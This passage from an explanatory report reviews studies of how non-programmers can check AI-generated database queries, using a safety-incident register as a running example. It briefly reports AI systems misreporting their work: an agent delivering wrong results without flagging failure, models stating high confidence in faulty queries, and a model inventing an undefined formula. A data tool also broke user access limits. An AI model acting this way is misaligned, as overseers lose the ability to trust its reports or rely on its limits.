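|---|---|
| Unit counted | Incidents, each counted once, whether or not anyone followed them up |
| Population | Incidents at system A rated high or critical, the two ratings that the company's safety policy calls serious |
| Period | From the start of 1 March until just before the start of 1 April, San Francisco time, by the date the incident happened |
| Exclusions | Drills, and duplicate reports of the same incident |
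| Missing values | Report incidents with no severity rating as a separate number |
| Expected range | 4 to 6, because the case file describes four serious incidents and the company's monthly report lists six incidents of any severity |

The answer should be "four, plus one not yet rated". The investigator gives the tool the whole specification instead of the original question. A result of 3, which either a faulty join or a filter on only "high" can produce, falls outside the expected range. The faulty join's row count of 5 falls within the range, so the specification still needs the instruction to count each incident once. The query may still not follow the specification, but an investigator who has written "high or critical" knows what to look for in the filters a tool displays.

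The expected range should come from documents or earlier reports, never from a first attempt with the tool. The investigator should also fill in the other entries before seeing the result, because someone who has seen two possible answers may prefer the definition that gives the expected one. AI agents can have the same bias. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data and question. If the investigator later has a good reason to change the specification, the report can give both versions and both results.

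These studies did not test a full specification of this kind, but two of them measured the effect of telling a model what the user meant. Sullutrone and colleagues gave each ambiguous question to two simulated users who meant different things by it. On databases from BIRD, models were right 20.3% of the time when they had to answer at once and 72.4% when they were told the intended meaning first. This difference probably exaggerates the benefit, because a model that guesses can normally satisfy only one of the two users, whereas real users may mostly want the common reading. In the test by Hu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol got 51.8% of answers right when it had to find the ambiguities itself and ask about them, and 74.6% when it was given the correct reading of each. A clear question therefore prevents many errors, but on difficult databases about a quarter of the answers may still be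 wrong.

### Tools that ask what the user means

A tool can ask a clarifying question instead of guessing or declining to answer. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set of 171 ambiguous questions. It got 22.8% right when it had to answer immediately and 74.3% when it could question a simulated user. The set contained only questions the model could answer once it knew every intended meaning, so asking about every ambiguity should have brought its score close to 100%.

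The model asked too few clarifying questions, raising on average 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities in each user question. When Li and colleagues told it to plan its clarifying questions first, it planned 4.1 and asked 3.3, often moving on to the query after a few replies. Other tests found the same problem. The tasks in Huo's BIRD-INTERACT contain about four ambiguities each, but systems asked for clarification only about once per task. The models that Sullutrone and colleagues tested classified about half of the ambiguous questions as clear. Once a model had asked a relevant question and received a reply, its accuracy was within about three points of what it achieved when given the meaning in advance.

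Li and colleagues then built a tool that keeps the planned questions on a list and blocks the final query until the model has asked or deliberately removed each one. The share of wrong answers in which the model had not asked about an ambiguity fell from 17.0% to 8.2%, and accuracy rose from 74.3% to 81.3%. On another set of 225 questions, this share fell from 19.1% to 8.4%, but accuracy stayed at 67.1%. The model asked about more of the ambiguities in that set but then went wrong for other reasons.

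An investigator can get some of this benefit without new software by telling the tool how many clarifying questions to ask. Claude got 64.9% of the 171 answers right when told to ask two questions and 88.9% when told to ask ten. In the longer sessions, about half of the questions concerned a real ambiguity, and nearly two per session were ones the user couldn't answer.

Multiple-choice questions may be easier on the user. Hu and colleagues compared them with free conversation, using OpenAI's o4-mini. Accuracy was about the same (42% and 44%), but multiple choice took a simulated user roughly half the effort, estimated from how much text it read and wrote. Eight real users rated the effort at 2.6 out of 7 with multiple choice and 3.5 with conversation. The study with real users did not measure whether they got the right answers.

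All the accuracy figures come from simulated users who already knew what they meant. A real investigator may not have decided whether to use the date an incident happened or the date someone reported it. A clarifying question is still useful because it shows there is a decision to make, but the investigator should consult the relevant policy before choosing.

### How a semantic layer works

A specification covers one question. A semantic layer stores approved definitions, measures and joins so that every question uses the same ones. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes the change as replacing the translation of arbitrary language into SQL with a narrower task, matching the question to an approved model of the data. An entry for the incident register might read:

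```yaml
serious_incident_count:
  count: distinct incident numbers
  required_filter: severity is high or critical
  missing_severity: report separately
  date: when the incident happened, San Francisco time
  can_be_split_by: system, month
```

When someone asks how many serious incidents system A had in March, the tool matches "serious incidents" to this entry, "system A" to an approved way of splitting the count, and "March" to the approved date. It then writes a query from those parts. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) describes a system of the same name in which a program checks the query's formula, joins, filters and access limits before the database runs it. If the query breaks a rule, the program returns it to the model with a list of faults, up to three times. After the query runs, the tool gives the answer along with the definitions and filters it used.

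Some semantic layers have no such checks. They are documents that the model reads but might not follow. Others build the query themselves from the approved parts and return an error if someone asks for a measure that doesn't exist.

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* tested the document form on three models. Its authors, Michael Rumiantsau and Ivan Fokeev, work for Cube, a company that sells semantic layers. They wrote 100 questions about a sample retail database with 25 tables and gave them to each model twice, once with only the schema and once with the schema and a document of about 9,000 characters. The document covered, for example, which table to use for sales, how to calculate a return rate and what "last quarter" means in data that end in 2009. Each model had one attempt per question, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results. Rumiantsau and Fokeev dropped one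 question because its reference query needed too much memory.

| Model | Right with schema only | Right with the document | Wrong answers the document corrected | Right answers it spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The gains of 17 to 23 percentage points are too large to be chance, but the differences between the models could be. The document corrected some very large errors. Without it, models often added up daily stock counts as if each day's stock were new, which gave totals about 1,000 times too high.

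The paper's title describes a comparison of hallucination, meaning confident wrong answers, but Rumiantsau and Fokeev report no separate rate for it, so their results don't show how many of the remaining wrong answers came with a warning. Cube has a commercial interest in the outcome, although it has published the code and data for others to check. The analyst who wrote the document had not seen the questions "in their final form", but may have seen earlier drafts that influenced it. A document written without any knowledge of the questions might help less.

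Pillai, who works at the car-services company Cox Automotive, compared giving a model written definitions with also enforcing rules automatically. The test asked 40 questions about 271,718 real complaints to the US vehicle-safety regulator. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 65% correctly with only the schema, 68% with approved definitions, and 100% with definitions, further rules and automatic checks. Most of the final 32-point gain may have come from writing down a missing rule rather than from the checks. The version with definitions alone wasn't told which manufacturer's records each user was allowed to see, and it broke that limit on 33% of questions. In a separate test on invented data, the checks sent back only 9 of 82 queries.

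### Objections to fixed definitions

Writing the definitions and keeping them current takes time from skilled people. Hu and colleagues spent about 2.5 hours per question listing meanings and writing a query for each combination. An outdated definition also gives wrong results without an error message, for example if a company adds a severity rating and nobody updates the definition of a serious incident.

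However, an investigation doesn't need to define a whole database. The document in Rumiantsau and Fokeev's test was only a few pages long, and an investigation of safety incidents might depend on a dozen terms. Each definition needs an owner and a date for its next review. For a question that nobody will ask again, a written specification takes less work than a semantic layer.

Investigators often ask new questions, which are harder to handle because a semantic layer may not define every term in them. If an investigator asks which incidents managers downgraded shortly before an audit, the layer may contain approved definitions of "incident" and "severity" but none of "downgraded". Many of the remaining errors in Rumiantsau and Fokeev's test involved calculations their document didn't cover. A tool may also make up a missing definition. When Pillai asked for a "year-over-year change" that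 his semantic layer did not define, Claude Opus 4.8 made up a formula in all three runs instead of refusing. Investigators can still use the approved definitions and write a specification for the rest, but they should mark any finding that relies on an unapproved definition, since it has less protection against error.

For oversight work, the strongest objection to approving definitions in advance is that one wrong definition makes every answer that uses it wrong in the same way. The error is hard to notice because the answers agree with one another. The benefit is that only one reading of "serious" has to be right, instead of a new one for every query.

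That tradeoff is usually worthwhile, because a person who can't read SQL can review a definition in plain language, and correcting it once corrects every later answer. The investigator can test the definition by reading the incident reports for about 20 records, deciding which incidents are serious, and checking whether the definition classifies them the same way. The sample should include records that the definition excludes, or the test will not reveal missed cases. If the wording could be disputed, running the query under both definitions shows whether the finding depends on which one is used.

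In an oversight investigation, the approved definitions often belong to the organisation under investigation, which may have chosen them to make its record look better. A company that defines a serious incident as one that injured a customer will count fewer incidents than a company that includes near misses. The investigator should use the definition in the law, the regulator's guidance or the terms of the inquiry, if there is one, and report the company's own figure beside the result.

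## Checking an answer without reading the query

An analyst who has settled what "serious" means still has to check whether the query counted the right incidents. Someone who knows the records can often do this without SQL, because a faulty query usually leaves out an incident that belongs in the count or counts one twice. A quick look at the result is not enough, because in Ipeirotis and Zheng's experiment, 34 of the 65 wrong answers from people using the AI tool were plausible, non-empty results.

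### Five checks on the incident register

The incident register lists five incidents at system A. Numbers 1 to 4 are serious and number 5 is low severity. Number 3 is the only critical one, number 4 has no follow-up, and number 1 has three follow-up actions. Most of the checks below need a list of the records behind the count. The analyst should ask for every row the query counted, including repeats, and check that the number of rows matches the reported count. If it doesn't, the tool has probably written a new query for the list, which may not contain the original fault.

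The quickest check is to compare the answer with a total from another source, such as the four serious incidents described in the case file. This exposes most large errors, whatever their cause, but misses a wrong query that happens to return the right number. If no such total exists, the analyst can still compare the answer with an upper limit. For example, System A had only five incidents of any severity, so a count of six serious ones must be wrong.

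An analyst can also pick a few incidents from the case file and look for each of them in the list. Incidents 1 and 2, which are ordinary cases with follow-up, would not reveal either error because they stay in the list despite the faulty join and the faulty filter. The join drops incident 4, and the filter drops incident 3. The best incidents to check are unusual ones, such as one from the last evening of the month or one with no severity rating.

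Looking up a record that should be in the results can't reveal records that don't belong there. Ipeirotis and Zheng asked participants how many authors in a database are named Adam. Four of the ten people using the AI tool submitted a query for any name containing "Adam", which returned 39 instead of 21 because it also counted Douglas Adams and others with that surname. Reading the list of matching names would have exposed the error, even though looking up an author called Adam would not.

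To find wrongly omitted cases, the analyst asks for the incidents at system A that the query left out. A correct query leaves out only number 5. If the list also includes number 4, the analyst can see that something is wrong even without suspecting a join. In a large register, the analyst can read only a sample of the excluded records, which will probably miss rare omissions. If 1% of the excluded records belong in the count, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of containing at least one of them.

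Analysts can find records missing from every category by checking that the parts add up to the total. At system A, the serious and low incidents should add up to five. If the model filters on "high" alone, it misses the critical incident and finds three serious incidents and one low one. The analyst should ask for "low" by name, because a model asked for "not serious" might include the critical incident there, and the sum would hide the error. The check also misses a fault that all the queries share. If every query joins the incidents to the actions and counts rows, the tool reports five serious incidents, no low ones and five in total. These figures add up and the total is correct, even though the serious and low counts are wrong.

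The last check is to get the number a different way. Rewording the question is a weak check because the model may write the same join again. It is better to export the incidents table, filter it in a spreadsheet and compare the result with the tool's list of incidents. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of beginners who made charts with AI, recommends showing people independently derived views of the same data, but warns that agreement shows consistency, not correctness. If the tool mistakenly filtered on "high" alone, an analyst who filters the spreadsheet the same way will get the same wrong list.

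The table applies these checks to five wrong queries, with each query's answer in brackets. In the row on adding up the ratings, every figure comes from a query with the same join as the original.

| Check | Inner join, counts rows (5) | Inner join, counts distinct incidents (3) | Filter on "high" alone (3) | Left outer join, counts rows (6) | Inner join, "high" alone, counts rows (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
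| Compare with the known total of 4 | exposed | exposed | exposed | exposed | missed |
| Look for incidents 1 and 2 | exposed | missed | missed | exposed | exposed |
| Look for incidents 3 and 4 | exposed | exposed | exposed | missed | exposed |
| Read what the query left out | exposed | exposed | exposed | missed | exposed |
| Add up the ratings | missed | missed | exposed | missed | exposed |
| Filter in a spreadsheet, compare lists | exposed | exposed | exposed | exposed | exposed |

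Only the spreadsheet exposes all five errors by itself, but a spreadsheet can't hold a register with millions of rows. The known total and a search for incidents 3 and 4 together expose all five, and both take only minutes.

Some other silent errors need small variations on these checks. For a rate, the analyst should ask for the two numbers behind it, because a missing incident is easier to notice in "three out of three" than in "100%". A list that stops at exactly 25 or 100 rows is probably incomplete. When the question is which system had the most incidents, asking for the top three will usually show any tie. None of the checks will find an unrecorded incident unless the analyst knows of it from another source.

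### How analysts check in practice

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals at a large software company judge analyses written by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. Eight of the ten analyses contained errors. Thirteen of the professionals were no more than somewhat comfortable with programming. The participants could read the AI's explanation and code, and could sort and filter the original data and the AI's intermediate tables.

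Gu and colleagues distinguish between examining the procedure (what the AI did) and examining the data (whether it makes sense). The analysts moved back and forth between the two. They examined the procedure at some point in 44 of 52 reviews, and in 41 of those they used the data to help. In 25 reviews they focused mainly on the data for a time, often after something in the procedure had looked wrong.

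The analysts came up with several of the five checks on their own. When the AI listed the top products of the brand Nivea, one analyst looked through the original table and noticed that the AI had left out a second brand, "Nivea Men". Another remarked that "Jurassic World is not a Bollywood movie". A third thought 2,800 flights into one city in a day sounded like too many, and the AI had counted bookings instead of flights. Others checked whether percentages added up to 100, or repeated the AI's filtering by hand and got a different result.

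The same habits could also mislead analysts. One of Gu's analysts reviewed the original data, used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, and accepted the analysis when the result matched. The AI had counted returned units instead of the number of different products, and the analyst's expectation contained the same mistake. An expectation is an independent check only if the analyst forms it before reading the explanation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar risk in questions about documents, where AI-written explanations made people rely more on the answers and notice fewer wrong ones. Another of Gu's analysts came to doubt a correct analysis because a merged table had an unexpected number of rows. A correct join can change the number of rows, so a surprising row count is a reason to inspect the merged table but is not enough to reject the answer.

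This was a qualitative study, so it didn't measure what share of mistakes the analysts caught, and the analysts knew that their job was to look for mistakes. People who aren't told to check may hardly do so. In *Vibe Visualizing*, beginners tried to verify the data only three times in 60 sessions. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) gave people four tools for checking claims in data-driven articles. Nine of the 22 participants asked an AI first and then confirmed its verdict by hand, while six worked by hand first. Participants drew charts for 67% of the claims but opened the table of underlying data for only 29%. A chart of monthly totals will not show that incident 4 is missing, so investigators probably need an explicit instruction to look at individual records.

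### Tools that show the steps

Several research teams have built checks of this kind into text-to-SQL tools. An older example is *DIY* (Debug-It-Yourself), by Narechania and colleagues. It breaks the query into steps, explains each one and runs it on a small sample of relevant records, so that users can work out the answer themselves and compare it with the tool's. They can also change the sample data, or use drop-down menus to correct how the tool matched words in the question to parts of the query.

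In an exploratory study with 12 users, people checked queries by inspecting the steps and editing the data, although Ipeirotis and Zheng note that some struggled to follow the explanations of joins. Checking against a sample can also miss errors. If the sample contained incidents 2 and 3 but not 1 or 4, the faulty join would return the same answer as a count by hand. Results from a sample may differ from those on the full database, which confused some users.

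*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids that problem by running each step on the whole database. The tool uses fixed rules to translate the query into numbered English sentences, so the explanation reflects the query that ran. A user can click on a sentence to see the rows that remain after that step, hover over a column's name to see the column, and rewrite any sentence that is wrong. In one example, a question about the first quarter of 2022 produces the step "Keep the records where month is January". The user extends this to January through March and adds a step for the year.

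In the incident register, the first step would merge the incidents with the actions, and clicking on it would show three rows for incident 1. The repeats are easy to see, but incident 4 would be missing, and the user would have to compare the merged table with the original to notice its absence.

Tian and colleagues tested SQLucid on 30 people at a university, half of whom had never used SQL. Each participant had ten minutes with each of three tools to answer eight questions. The other two tools were MISP, which gives users multiple-choice questions about uncertain parts of the query, and a version of DIY.

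| Tool | Tasks finished, of 8 | Finished tasks that were right | Right answers as a share of all 8 | Confidence, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 3.0 | 56% | 20% | 3.8 |
| DIY | 5.4 | 67% | 43% | 5.3 |
| SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% | 70% | 6.4 |

(The fourth column is a calculation from the number of right answers that Tian and colleagues report.)

With SQLucid, people who had never used SQL got an average of 5.4 out of eight tasks right, almost as many as the experts' 5.9. This is encouraging for investigators who cannot read a query. But 15% of the answers that people considered finished were wrong, and average confidence was close to the top of the scale.

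A second test with eight people compared SQLucid with simpler versions of itself. With only the editable sentences, people were 81.6% accurate on the tasks they finished, and adding the highlighting and each step's results raised this to 84.3%. Those features mainly saved time, since people finished 6.4 tasks instead of 4.9. Rai's students caught no more errors when they read a full explanation, so SQLucid's benefit may come from letting people correct a step and rerun the query. Neither test included a version without editing, which was needed to check this.

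In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) tried a similar idea on people who could read code. One of their two tools, Stepwise, shows the AI's assumptions and code one step at a time. The other, Phasewise, lists all the assumptions first, then a plan, then the code. Users can edit everything. Eighteen people used both tools and an ordinary chat assistant on six tasks, which the team had altered so that the AI always got them wrong at first.

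Participants knew they were responsible for finding the mistakes, yet in 31 of 108 attempts they declared the task finished while an error remained. This happened 13 times with the chat assistant, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise, and chance could easily produce differences of that size (p = 0.606). Phasewise and Stepwise did not make people faster either, but people felt more in control with them and found verification easier. An organisation choosing a tool therefore has reason not to rely on users' impressions.

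### A trial in which no tool helped

The strongest evidence against these interfaces comes from Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*. They gave 26 people wrong queries to repair, using a replica of DIY, a diagram of the query, a version of MISP, or only the query and its result. Nine participants were novices, ten knew some SQL and seven were experienced. Participants attempted an average of 22 tasks each.

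| Method | Queries repaired correctly | Average time for a correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the query by hand | 55% | 110 seconds |
| DIY | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Diagram | 60% | 116 seconds |
| MISP | 53% | 129 seconds |

Average accuracy was 0.56, and the methods did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.82) or time (p = 0.52). No method was significantly more accurate for any type of error or level of difficulty, although editing by hand was the fastest method on easy queries (p = 0.04). Participants repaired 73% of the easy queries but only 30% of the hard ones. They did better when the fault was in one place, such as a wrong value in a filter, than when it involved joining tables. Half of them ranked DIY as the most useful method, although it had not made them more accurate.

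Ning and colleagues think earlier trials were more favourable because they used simpler errors. Their own study used queries that the best models of the time had got wrong on the Spider benchmark. Their explanation is plausible, and it suggests that these interfaces will help less now that models make even fewer simple mistakes.

It doesn't fully explain the better results for SQLucid, which Tian and colleagues also tested on Spider questions. Three of SQLucid's four authors had worked on Ning's study, and they designed the tool to fix the problems that study had revealed. DIY's menus could replace one column with another but could not add a missing step, and participants in Ning's study had trouble telling whether their own repairs were right. SQLucid addresses both problems. Still, Tian and colleagues were comparing their own tool with tools they had adapted, and none of the studies covered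 here independently repeats the comparison.

The scores also measure different things. SQLucid's first query was right in 48% of the tasks, so someone who accepted every first query would have scored 48%. In Ning's study every query was wrong, so accepting them all would have scored zero. An accuracy of 85% in one and 56% in the other is therefore weak evidence about which tool is better.

Ning's comparison also put the tools at a disadvantage because it measured them against editing SQL by hand, which an investigator who can't read a query can't do. When participants ignored their assigned tool, the researchers counted the task as hand editing. Experienced participants ignored DIY in about half of their tasks and novices in about one in seven, so the experienced participants' skill probably raised the score for hand editing. With roughly 140 tasks per method, the trial could easily have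 missed a real improvement of ten percentage points, but its results make a large improvement from DIY, the diagram or MISP unlikely for people like the participants.

The two trials also don't report how often people recognised wrong answers in a mixture of right and wrong ones, which is what an investigator needs to do. Once an investigator knows that an answer is wrong, a specialist can repair the query. Most of Ning's participants considered DIY effective for finding the faulty part of a query, and half considered it no use for repairing it, but these are only their opinions.

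These results come from models that predate the current generation. Tian and colleagues used SmBoP, and Ning's wrong queries came from SmBoP and two other models of that era. Newer trials have not yet established whether the results hold for current models. Virk and Liu found in 2025 that business users still struggled with an AI's analysis after the researchers had split it into steps. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) included a study of real users with GPT-5.4, but it concerned general programming and finance, and most of its evaluation relied on simulated users because real ones would have cost too much.

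### Choosing the right answer on a tiny database

Another approach does not require explaining the query. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022), an AI model writes several candidate queries. A program then searches for a tiny database on which the candidates give different answers. A person works out the right answer from the few records, and the query that gives the same answer is probably correct.

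In one of their examples, the question asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. One candidate query finds the first names of all cat owners and all dog owners and keeps the names that appear in both lists. The fault is hard to see even for an expert, but the program can expose it with a database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The query returns "Alice", although anyone can see that neither student has both pets.

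For the question about serious incidents at system A, a round could use these three invented incidents:

| Incident | System | Severity | Follow-up actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | high | 4 |
| Y | A | high | 0 |
| Z | A | critical | 0 |

The investigator sees the question, the records and five options: 1, 2, 3, 4 or "none of the above". If "serious" means high or critical, the answer is 3. The candidates return the following:

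| Candidate query | Answer |
|---|---|
| High or critical, no join | 3 |
| High alone, no join | 2 |
| Inner join, counts distinct incidents | 1 |
| Inner join, counts rows | 4 |

People make mistakes, so the program doesn't discard the other candidates after one choice. It lowers their probability instead. Zhong and colleagues initially assumed that a person knows the right answer 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random. With five options, the person then chooses the right one with a probability of 0.7 + 0.3/5 = 0.76, and any particular wrong one with a probability of 0.06. Suppose that the correct query started with a probability of 30%, based on how often the model wrote it. After the investigator chooses 3, its probability is

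0.30 × 0.76 / (0.30 × 0.76 + 0.70 × 0.06) = 84%

A second correct choice, on a new database where this query again returns a different result from the others, would raise its probability to 99%. The program stops when one candidate's probability passes 90%, or after three rounds.

To find a useful database, the program generates many large random ones and keeps the one whose answer would reveal the most about which candidate is right. It then removes records a few at a time, trying to preserve the disagreement among the candidates. People saw databases with eight records on average.

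Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 240 Spider questions with 11 university students who had no SQL experience. The AI model's first choice was right for 59% of the questions, and the students' choices raised this to 75%. The database experts who wrote Spider's reference queries also scored 75%. Accuracy rose most on hard questions, from 43% to 73%, and only slightly on easy ones, from 78% to 83%.

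The students individually chose the right option 72% of the time, and the program combined the choices of two or three people per question. An investigator working alone would probably do worse than the combined result. Two members of the research team used the same method to establish the correct answers, which may have biased the results in the method's favour, although a lead author of Spider endorsed their corrections. They found a familiar join error in one of the experts' queries, which was meant to count the concerts by each singer but left out the singers who had given none.

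Some participants found the work boring and said they would not want to do it again. A few questions required tedious arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456. Others were ambiguous, such as how many friends Kyle has when two students are called Kyle. An investigator would at least know which meaning was intended.

This study used Codex, which is far weaker than current models. A newer model would more often include the right query among its candidates, which Codex did for 88% of the questions. But if every candidate contains the same fault, no database can distinguish them, and the investigator will never see a choice that reveals the fault. Shared faults may be more common with newer models, since the ten models that Sullutrone and colleagues tested tended to prefer the same reading of an ambiguous question.

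Recent work has mostly moved away from users who don't know SQL. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) also lets people narrow down a set of candidates, but they do it by accepting or rejecting pieces of SQL, which the paper says mainly suits people who know the language. *DPC* (2026) and *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances* (2026) keep the small test databases but replace the person with an AI model.

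An investigator can use the idea with only one query and no special software. The investigator invents a few records like X, Y and Z, including the unusual cases that matter most, and writes down the right answer. A colleague with database access then runs the generated query, unchanged, on a copy of the database that contains only those records. If the query returns 1 instead of 3, the investigator knows it is wrong without reading it.

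## Automated checks and tools that decline to answer

Few investigators have time to invent test records for every question they ask. An automated check can test every query, and if a query fails, the tool can decline to answer instead of showing a number that may be wrong. Computer scientists call this abstention. In published results, automated checks catch anywhere from under 10% to over 80% of wrong queries, depending on the check and on how obvious the mistakes are. Checks that catch more wrong queries usually also reject more correct ones, which leaves more questions unanswered.

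### Three checks by an AI model

Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, tested three checks that work without a reference answer. The researchers, all at Google, ran each check with the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro in a new session with no record of how the query was produced. One of the faulty queries on the incident register illustrates the checks. It joins system A's incidents to their follow-up actions, counts distinct incidents, and returns 3 instead of 4 because incident 4 has no follow-up.

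In a critique, the model reads the question, the schema and the query, and decides whether the query is correct. It will catch this fault only if it detects that the join drops incidents.

In a back-translation, one session of the model sees the query but not the investigator's question, and writes the question that the query would answer. Another session compares the two questions and scores the match from 1 to 5, with a 4 or 5 accepted. If a query wrongly counts only incidents that had a follow-up action, the comparison can reveal the fault when the back-translation reads "How many serious incidents at system A had a follow-up action?", but not when it leaves out the follow-up action.

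In a tiny-database test, the model invents a few records and predicts the answer to the question. A program then runs the query on those records and accepts it only if the result matches the prediction. This exposes the faulty join if the model happens to invent a serious incident without a follow-up action, but the query passes if every invented incident has one. Alrashed and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not guaranteed to cover all such edge cases.

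The questions used to test the checks came from BIRD, Spider and KaggleDBQA, a smaller benchmark of analytical questions. The wrong queries were real mistakes by a strong text-to-SQL system, because random errors would have been too easy to reject. The last column of the table shows the result of the earlier formula for wrong accepted answers when a tool gets 20% of its queries wrong.

| Check | Wrong queries caught | Right queries rejected | Average time | Accepted answers that are wrong |
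|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | 22.5% | 6.2% | 8 seconds | 17.1% |
| Back-translation | 34.2% | 15.8% | 41 seconds | 16.3% |
| Tiny-database test | 40.5% | 16.9% | 51 seconds | 15.2% |
| All three must accept | 63.6% | 32.6% | about 100 seconds in sequence | 11.9% |

The critique alone lowers the share of wrong answers only from 20% to 17.1%. Using all three checks lowers it to 11.9%, but the tool then rejects about a third of its right answers. Rai's students would have left 15.7% wrong, about the same as the tiny-database test, although they judged a different set of mistakes.

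Alrashed and colleagues also examined ten wrong queries that had passed both the back-translation and the tiny-database test. The main faults were missing columns and loosened filters, such as an "or" in place of an "and". A reader can see that a column is missing but may not notice that a loosened filter has made a count too high.

### How wrong reference answers distort the figures

Wrong reference answers make these checks look worse than they are. The benchmark records a false rejection when a check rejects a wrong reference query, and a missed error when a check accepts a correct query that disagrees with a wrong reference.

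The tiny-database test rejected 1,067 reference queries. Alrashed and colleagues examined 90 of them and found that the benchmark's reference query was wrong or its question ambiguous in 63 cases. These included 43 of the 45 cases where the test had accepted the tool's own query and 20 of the 45 where it had rejected both queries.

From this sample, they estimate that the test actually rejects only 4.2% of correct queries and catches 58.8% of wrong ones. At those rates, if a tool gets 20% of its queries wrong, 9.7% of the queries that pass the test would be wrong. Using the ends of both rates' 99% confidence intervals gives a range of about 8% to 12%.

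The correction probably makes the check look somewhat better than it is. The team looked for wrong references only among the queries the test had rejected, so the estimate leaves out any errors the test missed by accepting wrong references. The team was also judging its own check. It did not recalculate the rates for the critique or the back-translation, so those rates are not comparable with the corrected figure.

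### What abstention costs

Alrashed and colleagues then let the tool answer only when its query passed the checks. The table shows their percentages as answers per 1,000 questions.

| Checks used | Right answers | Wrong answers | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 730 | 270 | 0 |
| Critique | 684 | 211 | 105 |
| Tiny-database test | 574 | 148 | 278 |
| All three | 492 | 100 | 408 |

With all three checks, the share of answers that are correct rises from 73.0% to 83.1%, but the tool answers only 59.2% of the questions. It withholds 170 wrong answers and 238 correct ones. This trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. An oversight investigation will usually meet this condition, because one wrong figure can discredit a whole report. However, about one in six of the answers the tool does give is wrong according to the benchmark.

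Someone who can write queries has to deal with the 408 unanswered questions, although the tool had produced correct answers to more than half of them before declining. On BIRD, the critique wrongly rejected 9.5% of correct queries for simple questions and 20.0% for the most challenging ones, so a report that used only the answered questions would lean towards simple ones. Investigators should list the unanswered questions and never treat an abstention as a finding of no cases. If they keep rewording a question until the tool answers, they lose some of the protection that abstention provides, just as human reviewers do when they retry.

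Abstention helps a weak tool much less. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, used GPT-4o-mini, which answered only 45.1% of a set of BIRD questions correctly. With two stronger AI models judging its queries, it could answer 27% of the questions, and 24% of those answers were still wrong.

### Warning signs in the database

A program can detect signs of some faults without understanding the question. *SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how many women opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch. The query searched for the gender "Female", which the database records as "F", and also got the branch filter wrong. It returned 0, which a program can easily flag. The query also joined the wrong columns, so with both filters corrected it would still return 23, a plausible number, instead of the right answer, 26.

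The checker SQLens combines nine signals from the database with five judgements by the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows how some of these performed on BIRD queries from three text-to-SQL systems.

| Warning sign | Flagged queries that were wrong | Wrong queries it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal result | 98–100% | 7–37% |
| Filter that matches nothing | 76–96% | 8–47% |
| More tables than necessary | 55–74% | 9–16% |
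| Join on the wrong columns | 93–100% | 0.1–2% |
| The model's own yes-or-no check | 50–87% | 8–43% |

An abnormal result almost always means the query is wrong, but most wrong queries return normal-looking results. SQLens therefore weighs all the signs of error together, estimating how reliable each one is from how they agree with one another. It caught between 45% and 76% of the wrong queries from four systems. The 76% came from the least accurate system, whose mistakes may have been easier to find. For the most accurate system, it caught 45% and rejected about 19% of the right queries (calculated from the published figures), which is similar to the uncorrected result for the tiny-database test.

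Specific warnings also help a model repair its queries. When Gong and colleagues asked Claude to debug queries it had written from a basic prompt, without telling it what might be wrong, it repaired 22 and broke 21 correct ones. With SQLens's warnings, it repaired 66 and broke 16. Richardson found a similarly small gain from unguided review with GPT-4o-mini, where one round of self-review raised the share of correct queries from 45.1% to 46.8%. The model reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of the revised queries, so an analyst will probably learn very little by asking a tool whether it is sure.

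### Checking the query's plan

Before a database program runs a query, it turns the query into a plan of steps such as filtering, joining and counting. The HEROSQL checker in *Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* uses a small AI model to compare this plan, and the details of each step, with the question. The checker was trained on correct queries and on copies with one part deliberately changed.

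The paper measures how often the checker, HEROSQL, scores a randomly chosen correct query above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would achieve 50%. HEROSQL achieved between 60% and 70% on four benchmarks, which is useful for deciding what to review first but too weak for accepting answers automatically. The paper doesn't report what share of incorrect queries the checker would miss.

GPT-4o's accuracy on BIRD rose from 51.4% to 53.2% when it revised its queries using HEROSQL's feedback. Accuracy fell to 49.1% when the feedback came from a simple prompt asking a model to find errors, so a poor checker can make a tool less accurate than it would be with no checker.

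### Checks while an analysis runs

An AI agent that runs many steps before it answers has more chances to notice a problem. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 failed runs by DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own work. In 405 of them (70%), the agent still delivered a wrong result that looked normal, without reporting a failure.

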